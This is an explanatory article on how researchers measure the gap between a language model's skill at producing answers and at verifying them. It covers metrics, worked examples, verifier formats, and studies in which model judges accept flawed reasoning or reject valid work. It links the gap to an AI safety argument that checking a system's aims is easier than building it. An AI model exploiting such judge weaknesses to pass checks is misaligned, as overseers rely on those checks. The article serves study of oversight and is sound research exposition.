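# Measured generation-verification gaps in language models

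## What is compared when generation and verification are measured

A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large amount of writing, that continues a piece of text fragment by fragment. The continuation can be an answer to a question, or a verdict on whether a given answer is right. A model can be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other. Researchers speak of a generation-verification gap when a model or a person judges answers more reliably than a model produces them.

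Engineers exploit generation-verification gaps by drawing many answers from a model and keeping those that a judge approves, or by training a model further on answers it approved itself. An argument in AI safety also relies partly on the idea that it is easier to check whether a system pursues the aims its makers intended than to build one that does. Both depend on measurements of the gap, and researchers have published rather different measurements under the same name.

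Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France. The model that produces the answer is the *generator* (or *solver* in some papers). Researchers score its answer against the *ground truth*, the answer already on record, which here is Paris. The *verifier* receives the question and a proposed answer, say London, and accepts or rejects it without seeing the ground truth. It can fail by accepting a wrong answer such as London or by rejecting the correct one, Paris. A verifier may be a model, a person or a program such as a proof checker. Researchers call it *self-verification* when a model judges its own answers and *cross-verification* when it judges another model's.

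A generator's accuracy is a probability, because a model usually picks its words partly at random and may answer the same question differently on a second try. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) drew 64 answers from each model to each problem and took the share of correct ones as the model's pass rate on that problem. The model's accuracy on the dataset is its average pass rate over all problems. They counted an answer as correct when its final result matched the ground truth, whatever the quality of the reasoning, so a verifier that rejects a correct answer because its reasoning is bad is scored as wrong.

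### Why checking looks easier, and three kinds of gap

Some problems are far easier to check than to solve. The consultant John D. Cook, in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of the product of two 1000-digit primes. Recovering the primes from the product is practically impossible, but confirming a proposed pair takes a split second. A student can check a guessed solution to a differential equation by substituting it into the equation. Some optimisation methods also produce a certificate proving that their solution is optimal, so a phone can confirm what a large computer found. Cook notes that one solution is enough to prove that solutions exist, but showing that a problem has none requires knowing that the search missed nothing.

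In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei extends the idea to everyday work. A sudoku takes many trials to solve and almost no effort to check. The code behind a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. That check is incomplete, since a layperson won't see whether the site leaks passwords. Wei also gives cases where checking is no easier than generating, or harder. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers is about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a novel diet takes a moment to propose and years to test. Checking can become trivial once someone has done the work of preparing an answer key or a good set of test cases.

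Most of these examples concern time and effort, but nearly all measurements on language models concern error rates. A model may use a tenth as many words to judge an answer as to produce one, yet be wrong more often when judging. The model also usually checks an answer by reading it and writing a judgement, which can contain mistakes, rather than by running an exact procedure of the kind Cook has in mind.

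*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three classes of gap by what the verifier checks, how cleanly researchers can score the outcome, and how far they can trace the ability to particular training data.

Cook's examples and sudoku show the *computational* gap. Its background is the P versus NP question, which asks, roughly, whether a computer can efficiently solve every problem whose solutions it can efficiently check. Davidson and colleagues write that for many problems finding a solution is provably harder than checking one. That is too strong for the problems at stake in P versus NP, because the question remains open, though most computer scientists expect that P does not equal NP. The theory also describes how effort grows as problems get larger, so it helps little in predicting how a given model handles a small puzzle. Answers are easy to score because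 ground truth exists, but a model's skill at multi-step reasoning is hard to trace to its training data because it seems to draw on a large and scattered set of examples.

The *factual* gap is the difference between recalling a fact and recognising it. Psychologists have long studied this difference in people, who can often pick a name from a list when they couldn't have recalled it unaided. Some of their theories posit related but partly separate mechanisms for the two. Davidson and colleagues give two reasons to expect a similar difference in models. First, learning the boundary between true and false is generally easier than learning the full pattern needed to produce the truth. Second, giving a verdict means choosing between two words, while giving an answer means producing a whole sequence of them. Factual gaps are well suited to experiments because ground truth exists and an experimenter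 who invents a fact knows exactly which training sentences contained it.

The *aesthetic* gap is the gap between appreciating Shakespeare and writing like him. Models show something like it when they prefer a stronger model's output to their own but can't match it. Aesthetic quality has no agreed ground truth, so a researcher who wants to measure this gap must choose a stand-in. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, used the scores that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave each answer in a test of how well models follow instructions. A gap measured this way is relative to GPT-4's judgments. The terms "correct" and "wrong" in the formulas that follow presuppose a ground truth, so the formulas apply to aesthetic questions only as far as the stand-in can be trusted.

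### Judging accuracy against answering accuracy

Most of what follows needs only three quantities. The generator's accuracy is *a*. The verifier's *true positive rate*, *T*, is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its *false positive rate*, *F*, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Some papers instead report the true negative rate, 1 − *F*, which is the share of wrong answers that the verifier rejects.

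The most obvious way to compare the two abilities is to ask how often the verifier's verdicts are right and set that against how often the generator's answers are right. The verifier is right when it accepts a correct answer or rejects a wrong one, so, when it judges the generator's own answers,

judging accuracy = *aT* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *F*).

Davidson and colleagues apply this comparison to a model checking its own answers. They subtract the model's accuracy at answering from its accuracy at judging those answers. A positive difference means the model judges better than it answers.

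A verifier can have high judging accuracy because of the mix of right and wrong answers it is given, even if it cannot tell them apart. If a generator is right 90% of the time, a verifier that accepts every answer has a judging accuracy of 90%. If the generator is right only 10% of the time, a verifier that rejects every answer also reaches 90%.

One remedy is to subtract the accuracy a verifier could get by guessing. Davidson and colleagues do this in a setting where users propose answers for a model to confirm. They write α for the chance that the proposed answer is wrong and subtract the larger of α and 1 − α from the verifier's accuracy, because always giving the more common verdict would achieve that accuracy. If 10% of proposals are wrong, the verifier must score above 90% to have anything left, and a perfect verifier keeps 10 points. If half are wrong, it must score above 50%, and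 a perfect verifier keeps 50 points. The result measures how well the verifier distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, and it is on a different scale from the generator's accuracy.

*Balanced accuracy* deals with the same problem by giving right and wrong answers equal weight, however many there are of each:

balanced accuracy = ½ (*T* + 1 − *F*).

A verifier that always accepts has *T* = 1 and *F* = 1 and scores 50%. One that always rejects, or that guesses by coin flip, also scores 50%. Zhou and colleagues report this balanced score. They also balance the test itself by giving each verifier eight answers per problem and generator, four correct and four wrong where the generator supplied enough of each.

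Neither remedy addresses the fact that *F* depends on which wrong answers the verifier sees. Davidson and colleagues point out that "Banana" is much easier to reject than "London" as the capital of France. Two researchers who test the same model on the same questions can get different false positive rates because one wrote the wrong answers by hand and the other took them from a model's own mistakes. A model's own mistakes are presumably harder to reject, since each was plausible enough for a model to produce.

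### Accuracy before and after filtering

Another family of measures leaves the verdicts themselves unscored and looks at what they are good for. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, whose formula gave the term its most precise meaning, define the gap as the accuracy gained by keeping only the answers that the verifier favours. With *J*(*f*) for the average score of generator *f*,

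gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f*, filtered by verifier *g*) − *J*(*f*).

Their example is a school math problem that asks how much Weng earned for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour. A model gives five answers. Three reach the correct $10 by slightly different routes. One treats 50 minutes as half an hour and gets $6. The last makes the same mistake, adds an invented $2 bonus and gets $8. The generator's accuracy is 60%. The verifier correctly accepts two of the $10 answers and rejects the $6 answer, but it wrongly rejects the third $10 answer and accepts the $8 one. Two of the three accepted answers are correct, or 66.7%, so the gap is 6.7 percentage points.

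The verifier got three of five verdicts right, so its judging accuracy was 60%, the same as the generator's accuracy. Comparing judging with answering would therefore show no gap. Song and colleagues' measure is still positive, because the answers the verifier keeps are better on average than the original set.

The size of such a gap depends on how much room there is. A generator that is already right 99% of the time can gain one point at most, and Song and colleagues note that its remaining errors are likely to be subtle ones. They therefore define the *relative gap*, which divides the gap by the room left for improvement:

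relative gap = (accuracy after filtering − accuracy before) ÷ (1 − accuracy before).

In the babysitting example, accuracy could rise by at most 40 points and filtering raises it by 6.7, a relative gap of about 17%. For a whole dataset, Song and colleagues compute this fraction for each question and average the fractions, which generally gives a different result from dividing the average gain by the average possible gain.

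Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, start from a procedure called rejection sampling: the generator keeps producing answers to a question until the verifier accepts one. If the procedure may run as long as it needs to, the accuracy of the accepted answer approaches the verifier's *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are correct. Their *verifier gain* is the improvement this brings:

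verifier gain = precision − *a*, where precision = *aT* ÷ (*aT* + (1 − *a*)*F*).

The numerator is the share of all answers that are both correct and accepted, and the denominator is the share that the verifier accepts, whether correct or not. Verifier gain describes the limit of unlimited attempts, while real systems stop after some number. Lu and colleagues tested it against actual rejection sampling with at most ten attempts, and it predicted the measured improvement better at ten attempts than at three.

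### Two generators, worked through

The figures in this section are invented, to show how the measures behave.

In this example, a generator is right 60% of the time, and its verifier accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts 48 of the 60 correct ones and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Its verdict is right on the 48 correct answers it accepts and the 28 wrong ones it rejects, so its judging accuracy is 76%, above the generator's 60%. Of the 60 answers it accepts, 48 are correct, or 80%, so the verifier gain is also positive, at 20 points.

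A better generator might be right 90% of the time, with a verifier that accepts 85% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 900 are correct, and the verifier accepts 765 of them. It also accepts 50 of the 100 wrong answers and rejects the other 50. Its verdicts are right 815 times (765 correct answers accepted and 50 wrong ones rejected), a judging accuracy of 81.5%, which is 8.5 points below the generator's accuracy. By accuracy alone, this system answers better than it judges. Yet 765 of the 815 answers the verifier accepts are correct, about 94%, so someone who uses only accepted answers gets a wrong one about 6% of the time instead of 10%.

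The verifier was wrong more often than the generator but still improved its results, because most of the verifier's mistakes were rejections of correct answers. In rejection sampling, rejecting a correct answer only requires another draw, while accepting a wrong one puts an error in the output. The verifier rejected half of the wrong answers and only 15% of the correct ones (135 answers).

The table sets these two systems beside the babysitting example and a verifier that flips a coin over the answers of a weak generator.

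| | Babysitting example | 60% generator | 90% generator | 30% generator, coin-flip verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 66.7% | 80% | 85% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 50% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Judging accuracy | 60% | 76% | 81.5% | 50% |
| Judging minus answering accuracy | 0 | +16 points | −8.5 points | +20 points |
| Balanced accuracy | 58.3% | 75% | 67.5% | 50% |
| Share of accepted answers correct | 66.7% | 80% | 93.9% | 30% |
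| Verifier gain | +6.7 points | +20 points | +3.9 points | 0 |
| Gain as a share of the room left | 17% | 50% | 39% | 0 |

The generator answers with 30% accuracy and the coin judges those answers with 50% accuracy, so the plain comparison gives the largest "gap" in the table. Yet filtering the answers with the coin does not improve accuracy.

### When filtering helps

The pattern has a short proof. Write *q* for the share of all answers that the verifier accepts, so that *q* = *aT* + (1 − *a*)*F*. Then

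gain = *aT*/*q* − *a* = *a*(*T* − *q*)/*q*.

Substituting for *q* gives *T* − *q* = *T* − *aT* − (1 − *a*)*F* = (1 − *a*)(*T* − *F*), and therefore

gain = *a*(1 − *a*)(*T* − *F*) ÷ *q*.

If the generator is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and the verifier accepts some answers, then *a*, 1 − *a* and *q* are all positive, so the gain has the same sign as *T* − *F*, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. The gain is positive when the verifier accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, zero when the rates are equal, and negative when it accepts wrong answers at a higher rate. The generator's accuracy affects only the size of the gain. Balanced accuracy equals ½ + ½(*T* − *F*), so it exceeds 50% exactly when the gain is positive.

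Song and colleagues state a more general condition, which also covers verifiers that give scores instead of yes or no. The gap is positive if, for every question, the weight an answer receives correlates positively with its true quality. For a yes-or-no verifier and right-or-wrong answers, the correlation is positive exactly when *T* is greater than *F*.

The plain comparison obeys a different rule. Judging accuracy exceeds answering accuracy when

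(1 − *a*)(1 − *F*) > *a*(1 − *T*),

in words, when the verifier catches more wrong answers than it throws away correct ones. This condition does depend on the generator. The verifier with rates of 85% and 50% satisfies it for any generator below about 77% accuracy and fails it for any generator above. Nothing about the verifier's discernment changes at 77%. There are simply fewer errors left to catch and more correct answers to reject by mistake. As generators improve, then, the plain comparison tends to turn negative unless *T* rises with them, and someone who reads the trend as a loss of judging ability may be looking at an effect of arithmetic.

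*T* > *F* is a weak requirement, and a positive gain can be too small to be worthwhile. Filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by *T*/*F*, so precision depends on that ratio. The 60% generator starts with odds of 3 to 2, which its verifier multiplies by 0.8/0.3 to give 4 to 1. The 90% generator starts at 9 to 1, and its verifier multiplies the odds by only 1.7. A verifier that accepts few wrong answers is therefore very useful even if it rejects many correct ones, as long as the generator can make enough attempts.

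Applying the formula to a whole dataset at once can also mislead. Suppose half the questions in a dataset are easy, and the generator gets 90% of them right, while the other half are hard, and it gets 10% of them right. The verifier accepts every answer to an easy question and rejects every answer to a hard one. Over the pooled answers, the generator's accuracy is 50%, *T* is 90%, *F* is 10%, and the verifier gain is 40 points. Yet the verifier only separates easy questions from hard ones, and can't tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Its judgments are therefore useful only when hard questions can be left unanswered.

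Song and colleagues avoid the problem by filtering answers within each question. Zhou and colleagues do the same. For each question, they calculate the share of accepted answers that are correct, or use the generator's unfiltered pass rate if the verifier rejects every answer, and then average over questions. Their figure for this imaginary dataset would be zero. Lu and colleagues' formula, as written, pools answers across questions.

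### Opposite signs

Jiang and colleagues had a model produce a handful of answers to each question, then pick the best from the full list. Their measure, DG-DIFF (for discrimination minus generation), is the score of the picked answer minus the score of one drawn at random from the same list. It resembles Song and colleagues' gap, with a choice in place of a filter, and zero again means that the model's judgement added nothing. On the 2023 and 2024 models they tested, the values were mostly small or negative. On trivia questions, the answers picked by Meta's LLaMA-2 7B were right 20.2% of the time and the random ones 37.1%. Two features of the measure lower it. If a model's answers to a question are all right or all wrong, DG-DIFF is zero for that question however well the model judges, and Jiang and colleagues kept the sampling conservative so that every answer would be a probable one. Also,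 when a model failed to name a choice in the required format, they gave it the score of the worst answer on the list, though they report that such failures were rare, often under 5%.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same term for a gap that runs in the other direction. It defines the gap as coverage minus the accuracy of the answer that the verifier selects. Coverage, which the paper calls Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K sampled answers is correct. A large positive gap means that the verifier often fails to select a correct answer when the generator has produced one, so the aim is to shrink it.

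Coverage is 100% on the five babysitting answers because at least one is correct. A verifier that picked at random among the three answers it accepted would be right 66.7% of the time, so the gap would be 33.3 points by this definition and 6.7 points by Song and colleagues' definition. A perfect verifier would reduce the first gap to zero and raise the second to its maximum of 40 points.

Some findings have the opposite sign because the researchers tested something different. West, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Generative AI Paradox* that models may be better at generating than at understanding, which would reverse the usual gap. According to Jiang and colleagues, that work tested whether a model could identify the true answer among distractors, which need not be an answer the model would ever have produced. The test is evidence about understanding, but much weaker evidence about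 whether a model can improve its own output by filtering it.

Trivia is a sharper case because two groups' results appear to contradict each other. Song and colleagues report gaps near zero on factual questions, while Davidson and colleagues report robust ones. Davidson and colleagues attribute the difference to training, saying that the gap disappears for facts a model has seen often enough. That may well be right, but the two groups also used different tests. Song and colleagues had models filter their own answers, while Davidson and colleagues mostly asked models to confirm or reject supplied statements, half of them true and half false. A model could do well on supplied statements and still be unable to tell its own plausible errors from its correct answers, so both results could hold.

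## How a model judges a single answer, and where its verdicts go wrong

A model's true positive rate and false positive rate both depend on how researchers obtain the verdict, how hard the problem is and which generator wrote the answer.

### Ways of obtaining a verdict

The method that takes the least computation is to show a model the question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and read off the probability that the model gives to "Yes" as its next word. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) used this probability as a score. The model reads the answer once and writes nothing, and the same answer gets the same score each time because nothing is sampled at random. The method requires access to the model's word probabilities, which the makers of several leading models do not provide. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a workaround in which a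 closed model writes the reasoning and an open model reads it and supplies the probabilities.

A verifier can also write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict or a mark. This lets it work through the steps of a solution, but it takes many more words, and the verdict may change from one try to the next. Zhang and colleagues therefore had their verifier write 32 separate checks of each answer and averaged the probabilities of "Yes". On grade-school math problems, averaging just two checks did better than using the single check the model writes when it always picks the most likely next word.

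When a model marks answers in whole numbers, many of them tie. The method in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* reduces ties by using the probabilities of several possible marks instead of the single mark the model prints. Repeating the evaluation makes the score vary less, and splitting the evaluation into separate criteria makes the score depend less on the prompt's wording. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that many of these scores still lie close together, as do the margins between the best two answers.

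Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *V1* that a score given to a single answer is unreliable because the verifier has nothing to compare the answer with, and that verifiers often give high marks to plausible wrong solutions. They instead show the model two of its own answers together and have it mark both from 1 to 10. Each win is weighted by its margin, so a 9 to 2 win counts for 7/9 and a 6 to 5 win for 1/9, and an answer's final score is its weighted share of wins. To avoid comparing every pair, they match answers with similar records, much as in a Swiss chess tournament. The conference slides for *V1* report results on programming problems for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. With 64 model calls for each method, pairwise comparison selected a correct answer 45% of the time and separate marking did so 33% of the time.

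Pairwise comparison ranks answers, so it picks a winner even when every answer is wrong. The order in which the verifier sees the two answers can also affect its verdict. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that two judges in commercial use had a position bias above 0.10 even though they gave nearly the same verdicts when retested (reliability above 0.95), so repeating a test does not expose an error that a judge makes every time.

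A *reward model* is a language model trained to output a score instead of text. Usually one extra layer turns the model's internal representation of the question and answer into the score. The model scores an answer in a single pass, but training it requires many answers already labelled as right or wrong, or as better or worse.

Zhang and colleagues show how such a score can fail. In one example, Tim replaces a $60 cable package with Netflix for $10 and two other services at $10 each, with 20% off those two for buying them together. The correct saving is $34. A generated solution took $10 as the price of both services instead of each, so it charged $8 for the pair and got $42. The reward model scored this solution 0.999 out of 1. A verifier they had trained to write out its reasoning found the mistake and scored it 0.0015.

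Verifiers of this last type are called *generative verifiers*. When one built on Google's Gemma2-9B chose among answers from the larger Gemini 1.0 Pro, the share of grade-school problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. It also chose better than Gemini 1.0 Pro did as an untrained judge with the same number of written checks. Generative verifiers that gave a verdict without written reasoning did about as well as ordinary reward models or slightly better, so most of the gain seems to come from the written reasoning.

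The table compares the work that each format takes for 16 answers to one problem.

| Format | Work for 16 answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | 16 readings | A score for each answer |
| Mark after written reasoning | 16 written checks | A mark for each answer, with ties |
| Pairwise, every pair | 120 written comparisons | A ranking |
| Pairwise, tournament | 16 to 48 written comparisons | A ranking |
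| Trained reward model | 16 readings, after training | A score for each answer |
| Trained generative verifier, 32 checks each | 512 written checks, after training | A score for each answer |

### Verifying what a model cannot generate

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, studied a verifier that is also a generator. A language model gives some probability to every possible answer. After training a model on pairs of better and worse answers, researchers can use the change in an answer's probability as its reward:

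reward = β × ln(probability after training ÷ probability before training),

where β is a positive constant. Razin and colleagues call this an *implicit reward model*. Raising an answer's reward always means making the model more likely to produce it. It seems to follow that such a model must learn to generate correct answers in order to verify them, and that it will verify badly wherever generating is the harder task.

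Razin and colleagues proved that a model can rank correct answers above wrong ones and still rarely produce a correct answer. Suppose the correct answers to a problem have a total probability of one in a billion before training. Training triples the probability of each correct answer and slightly lowers the probability of every wrong one. Each correct answer now has a reward of β ln 3, or about 1.1β, and each wrong answer has a reward just below zero. The model ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, but it would produce a correct answer only three times in a billion attempts.

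The general theorem replaces the factor of 3 with e^(δ/β), where δ is the margin by which the reward of any correct answer exceeds that of any wrong one. A model can achieve that margin even if its chance of generating a correct answer grows by at most this factor. The factor does not depend on how hard the problem is, so correct answers that were extremely rare before training can remain so afterward.

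The theorem shows that such a verifier can exist, but not that ordinary training will find one. Razin and colleagues tested whether it would using Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes along the lines of a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but unless P = NP, no efficient procedure can find a Hamiltonian cycle in every network that has one. The team trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, on networks that each contained at least one such cycle. For each network, the training data paired an ordering of the points that forms a Hamiltonian cycle with one that does not.

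The trained model ranked the true cycle above the false one in 99.3% of test pairs, averaged over three training runs. An ordinary reward model built from the same language model scored 98.0%. When Razin and colleagues had the first model generate cycles, none were correct, even for networks from its training data.

That is an unusually clear case of verifying without generating. The two scores are not on the same scale, though, because a coin flip ranks half of all pairs correctly, while a random ordering of the points rarely forms a cycle. A route can also be checked quickly by looking up whether a line joins each point to the next. A verifier checking a math solution often has no such shortcut and may have to solve the problem itself.

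Generating seems to help with verifying even where it isn't necessary. Zhang and colleagues found that training a verifier on correct solutions as well as verdicts improved its verdicts on every task they tried, although including too many solutions could make them worse. A model's internal representations may also contain more information about an answer than its written verdict does. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that a trained probe could extract good judgments from the internal representations of small models, even though those models were weak at generating.

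### Difficulty, generator strength and the verifier's own ability

Zhou and colleagues tested 14 open models, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-4o. None had special training as a verifier, and each of the 15 served as both generator and verifier. Twelve benchmarks supplied 2,347 math problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 problems that require reasoning about a text or a scientific question. The verifier wrote its reasoning and then a verdict of "Correct" or "Incorrect". Zhou and colleagues defined a problem's difficulty as the average pass rate of all the generators on it, so a problem that most models solve counts as easy.

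Across four groups of problems sorted by difficulty, the true positive rate (the share of correct answers that verifiers accepted) rose steadily from the hardest group to the easiest. The share of wrong answers they rejected showed no clear trend. The verifiers' written reasoning suggests one cause of the rise. Verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare results. On a hard problem, their own solution is more likely to be wrong, so they more often reject a correct answer that disagrees with it.

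Generator strength showed the opposite pattern, with little effect on how often verifiers accepted correct answers but a large effect on how often they caught wrong ones. For a fair comparison, Zhou and colleagues measured error detection only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once, and drew one wrong answer per problem from each generator. On math, the open model Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from the small Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

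Filtering multiplies the odds of a correct answer by *T*/*F* (Section 1). Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the weak generator's errors, so filtering could multiply the odds by at most 3.1, even if the model accepted every correct answer. It accepted 83% of the strong generator's errors, which limits the factor to 1.2.

Zhou and colleagues looked at individual examples to see why. A weak generator tends to contradict itself, which makes its errors easier for the verifier to detect. A strong generator may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from the mistake, so its solution looks good. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) reports a compatible result for the explanations that models attach to their answers. Across seven models and five benchmarks, larger size and further training made the answers much more accurate, but the explanations were no better at helping raters tell right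 answers from wrong ones, and on wrong answers they sometimes helped less.

Models that solve more problems are generally better verifiers. Averaged over all problems, balanced accuracy rose almost in a straight line with the verifier's own pass rate, but the pattern changed with difficulty:

- On hard math problems, which 10–30% of attempts solved, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65% once the verifier's own pass rate reached 10–20%. On hard knowledge questions it hardly changed with ability, and on hard text-reasoning problems it was below 50%, worse than guessing.
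- On problems of medium difficulty, which 40–50% of attempts solved, balanced accuracy rose steadily with ability, with a correlation above 0.9.
- On easy problems, which 80–90% of attempts solved, small improvements among the ablest verifiers brought disproportionately large gains, though verifiers with similar pass rates could also differ widely.

This affects which verifier to choose for a given generator and problem. Filtering with GPT-4o as the verifier shrank the gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5. That was on 181 math problems of one difficulty level, but filtering also narrowed most such gaps when Zhou and colleagues used whole datasets. Replacing the small verifier Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o made the most difference on problems of medium difficulty with weak or middling generators. On very easy or very hard problems, or with a strong generator, the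 two verifiers gave similar gains, mainly because neither helped much.

Most of these models are now several generations old, but Zhou and colleagues included two *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out long reasoning before they answer. The reasoning models, unlike the other verifiers, caught more errors on easier problems, but they too missed more errors when the generator was stronger.

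### Accepting errors and rejecting good work

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR, found that models were often less accurate at verifying solutions than at solving the same problems. This happened with multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems. Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?*, had two models answer questions about a passage and then judge their own answers. On three of four benchmarks, the models answered more accurately than they judged. When judging, they attended three to five times less to the passage than when answering, and they barely attended to the candidate answer.

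Both papers make the plain comparison from Section 1, between accuracy at judging and accuracy at answering, so neither result means that filtering with these verifiers would make answers worse.

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* found that models accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected wrong ones. Filtering still helps as long as *T* exceeds *F*. The models also missed small, local errors in otherwise correct solutions. This is a more serious problem, because if a verifier cannot distinguish a correct solution from a copy with one altered step, *T* equals *F* for those two answers and filtering gains nothing. Giving the models a rubric with explicit criteria made their verdicts more accurate.

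A rubric is not always enough. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took math problems with correct solutions and spoiled the reasoning without changing the final answer. They removed a premise from the question, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, or had a model write a circular argument. Nine reasoning models then graded these solutions from 0 to 3, using instructions and six graded examples that explained what counted as a flaw. Any grade below 3 counted as correct.

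The models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, and they graded well when the reasoning and the answer were both right or both wrong. On the spoiled solutions, OpenAI's o1 graded 25.2% correctly, its later GPT-5 51.6%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine models, 83.4%. Newer models are clearly better at this, but Claude Fable 5 still gave full marks to about one spoiled solution in six.

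Relative to how well they solved problems, people graded better than most of the models did. In a test by Sun and colleagues, 195 Americans solved 80.8% of the problems correctly and correctly graded 74.5% of the spoiled solutions. These percentages are not strictly comparable with the models', because people saw only grade-school problems, while the models also faced harder ones, on which they graded worse. A few of the supposed flaws are also debatable. A solution that skips a step may just be terse, and people graded those solutions at close to chance.

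Sun and colleagues' main explanation is that a model solves the problem itself, sees that the student's answer matches its own, and then grades the reasoning leniently. In one example, a circular solution to a puzzle about toy trucks included the claim that the answer was "axiomatically mandated" to be 20. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited the student with an equation the student had never written.

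Sun and colleagues tested whether the right answer caused such verdicts, using four open models and spoiled solutions that each model had wrongly accepted. They replaced the model's internal activations at the final answer with those for a wrong answer, the correct number plus one. Between 52% and 86% of the verdicts flipped, depending on the model, although the flawed steps were unchanged. The answer is probably not the only cause, since some kinds of flaw fooled the models far more often than others.

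Under Zhou and colleagues' scoring rule, which is based only on the final answer, accepting one of these solutions would count as a correct verdict. That is reasonable when someone only needs the number, but not when they need an argument they can rely on. Final answers can be correct much more often than the reasoning behind them. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), human evaluators examined solutions to olympiad-style math problems by models trained with rewards for correct final answers, such as DeepSeek-R1. The final answer was correct in 80.1% of cases, and the reasoning was correct in 39.7%.

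Verifiers can also be too strict. In *Beyond the Answer Key*, Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) gave open models valid solutions to linear equations that did not follow the standard form. Before any extra training, the models rejected 75.6% to 85.3% of them. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024), an earlier study of judges on math problems, also suggests that form affects verdicts. Simple features of the wording, such as sequences of parts of speech, predicted 70% of the judges' decisions. The judges also tended to prefer answers from the stronger model, even when those answers were wrong.

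### Checking and then revising

In *self-correction*, a model answers a question, looks for mistakes in its answer and revises it. This demands more of its judgment than filtering does, because the model must also do something useful with an answer it has rejected. Let *s* be the share of rejected wrong answers that the revision fixes, and *d* the share of rejected correct answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

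(1 − *a*)(1 − *F*)*s* − *a*(1 − *T*)*d*.

If the revision is simply a fresh attempt and all questions are equally hard, then *s* = *a* and *d* = 1 − *a*, and the expression reduces to *a*(1 − *a*)(*T* − *F*). This is positive whenever *T* exceeds *F*, the same condition as for filtering. But a model that has just been told to find a mistake may change its answer whether or not there is one. If it is as likely to spoil a correct answer as to fix a wrong one, *s* equals *d*, and accuracy improves only if the verifier rejects more wrong answers than correct ones. Judging accuracy exceeds answering accuracy under the same condition, so comparing the two is close to the right test for self-correction, though it is a poor test for filtering.

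The invented generator in Section 1, which is right 90% of the time, shows the difference. Out of 1,000 answers, its verifier rejects 50 wrong ones and 135 correct ones. If revision fixes 40% of these wrong answers and spoils 40% of the correct ones, it gains 20 correct answers and loses 54, so accuracy falls from 90% to 86.6%. Replacing all 185 rejected answers with fresh attempts would raise accuracy to about 93%.

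In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models such as GPT-4 review and revise their own answers without outside help. Accuracy did not improve and often fell. Some earlier studies had reported gains, but they had used the ground truth to decide when to stop revising, so revision could not make a correct answer wrong.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*, tested GPT-4 on number puzzles, graph colouring and planning. Its results got worse when it criticised its own answers and better when an exact program checked them. Most of the improvement remained when GPT-4 simply tried again after each rejection, without further feedback from the program. A survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their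 Own Mistakes?*, similarly concluded that self-correction worked where reliable outside feedback was available or the task was unusually easy to check. Most of the models that Jiang and colleagues tested were little or no better than a random draw at picking among their own answers, which may explain why models needed outside help.

Reasoning models often re-check their work before giving a final answer, which blurs the line between answering and correcting. More recent work has mostly tested how well they judge answers rather than how well they revise them, with mixed results. Singh and colleagues found that pairwise comparison helped GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, choose among its own solutions, raising its score on competition math by up to 10 points. But Lu and colleagues advise against using strong reasoning models to verify their own answers, because the gain is minimal.

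Sun and colleagues used another model to label the graders' written reasoning. Its labels matched human ones in 74 of 100 sampled cases, so they are only a rough guide. In some cases the grader missed the flaw, and in others it noticed something odd but made up a justification for it. A model that checked its own work this way would leave many mistakes in place, because it would usually reach the same answer if it solved the problem again.

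## How the gap changes with model size and training

Song and colleagues found that larger models gain more from checking their own answers, relative to their room for improvement. Lu and colleagues found that the strongest models they tested gain almost nothing from it, and they note the apparent contradiction. Much of it comes from differences in what each group measured and which models they tested.

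Developers usually build a language model in two stages. *Pre-training* on a large body of text produces a *base model*, which continues text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. *Post-training* then teaches it to answer questions and carry out requests. This stage may include *reasoning post-training*, which rewards the model for correct final answers to problems. Song and colleagues ran their main experiments only on base models to exclude the effects of post-training. Lu and colleagues mostly tested post-trained models.

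### Base models checking their own answers

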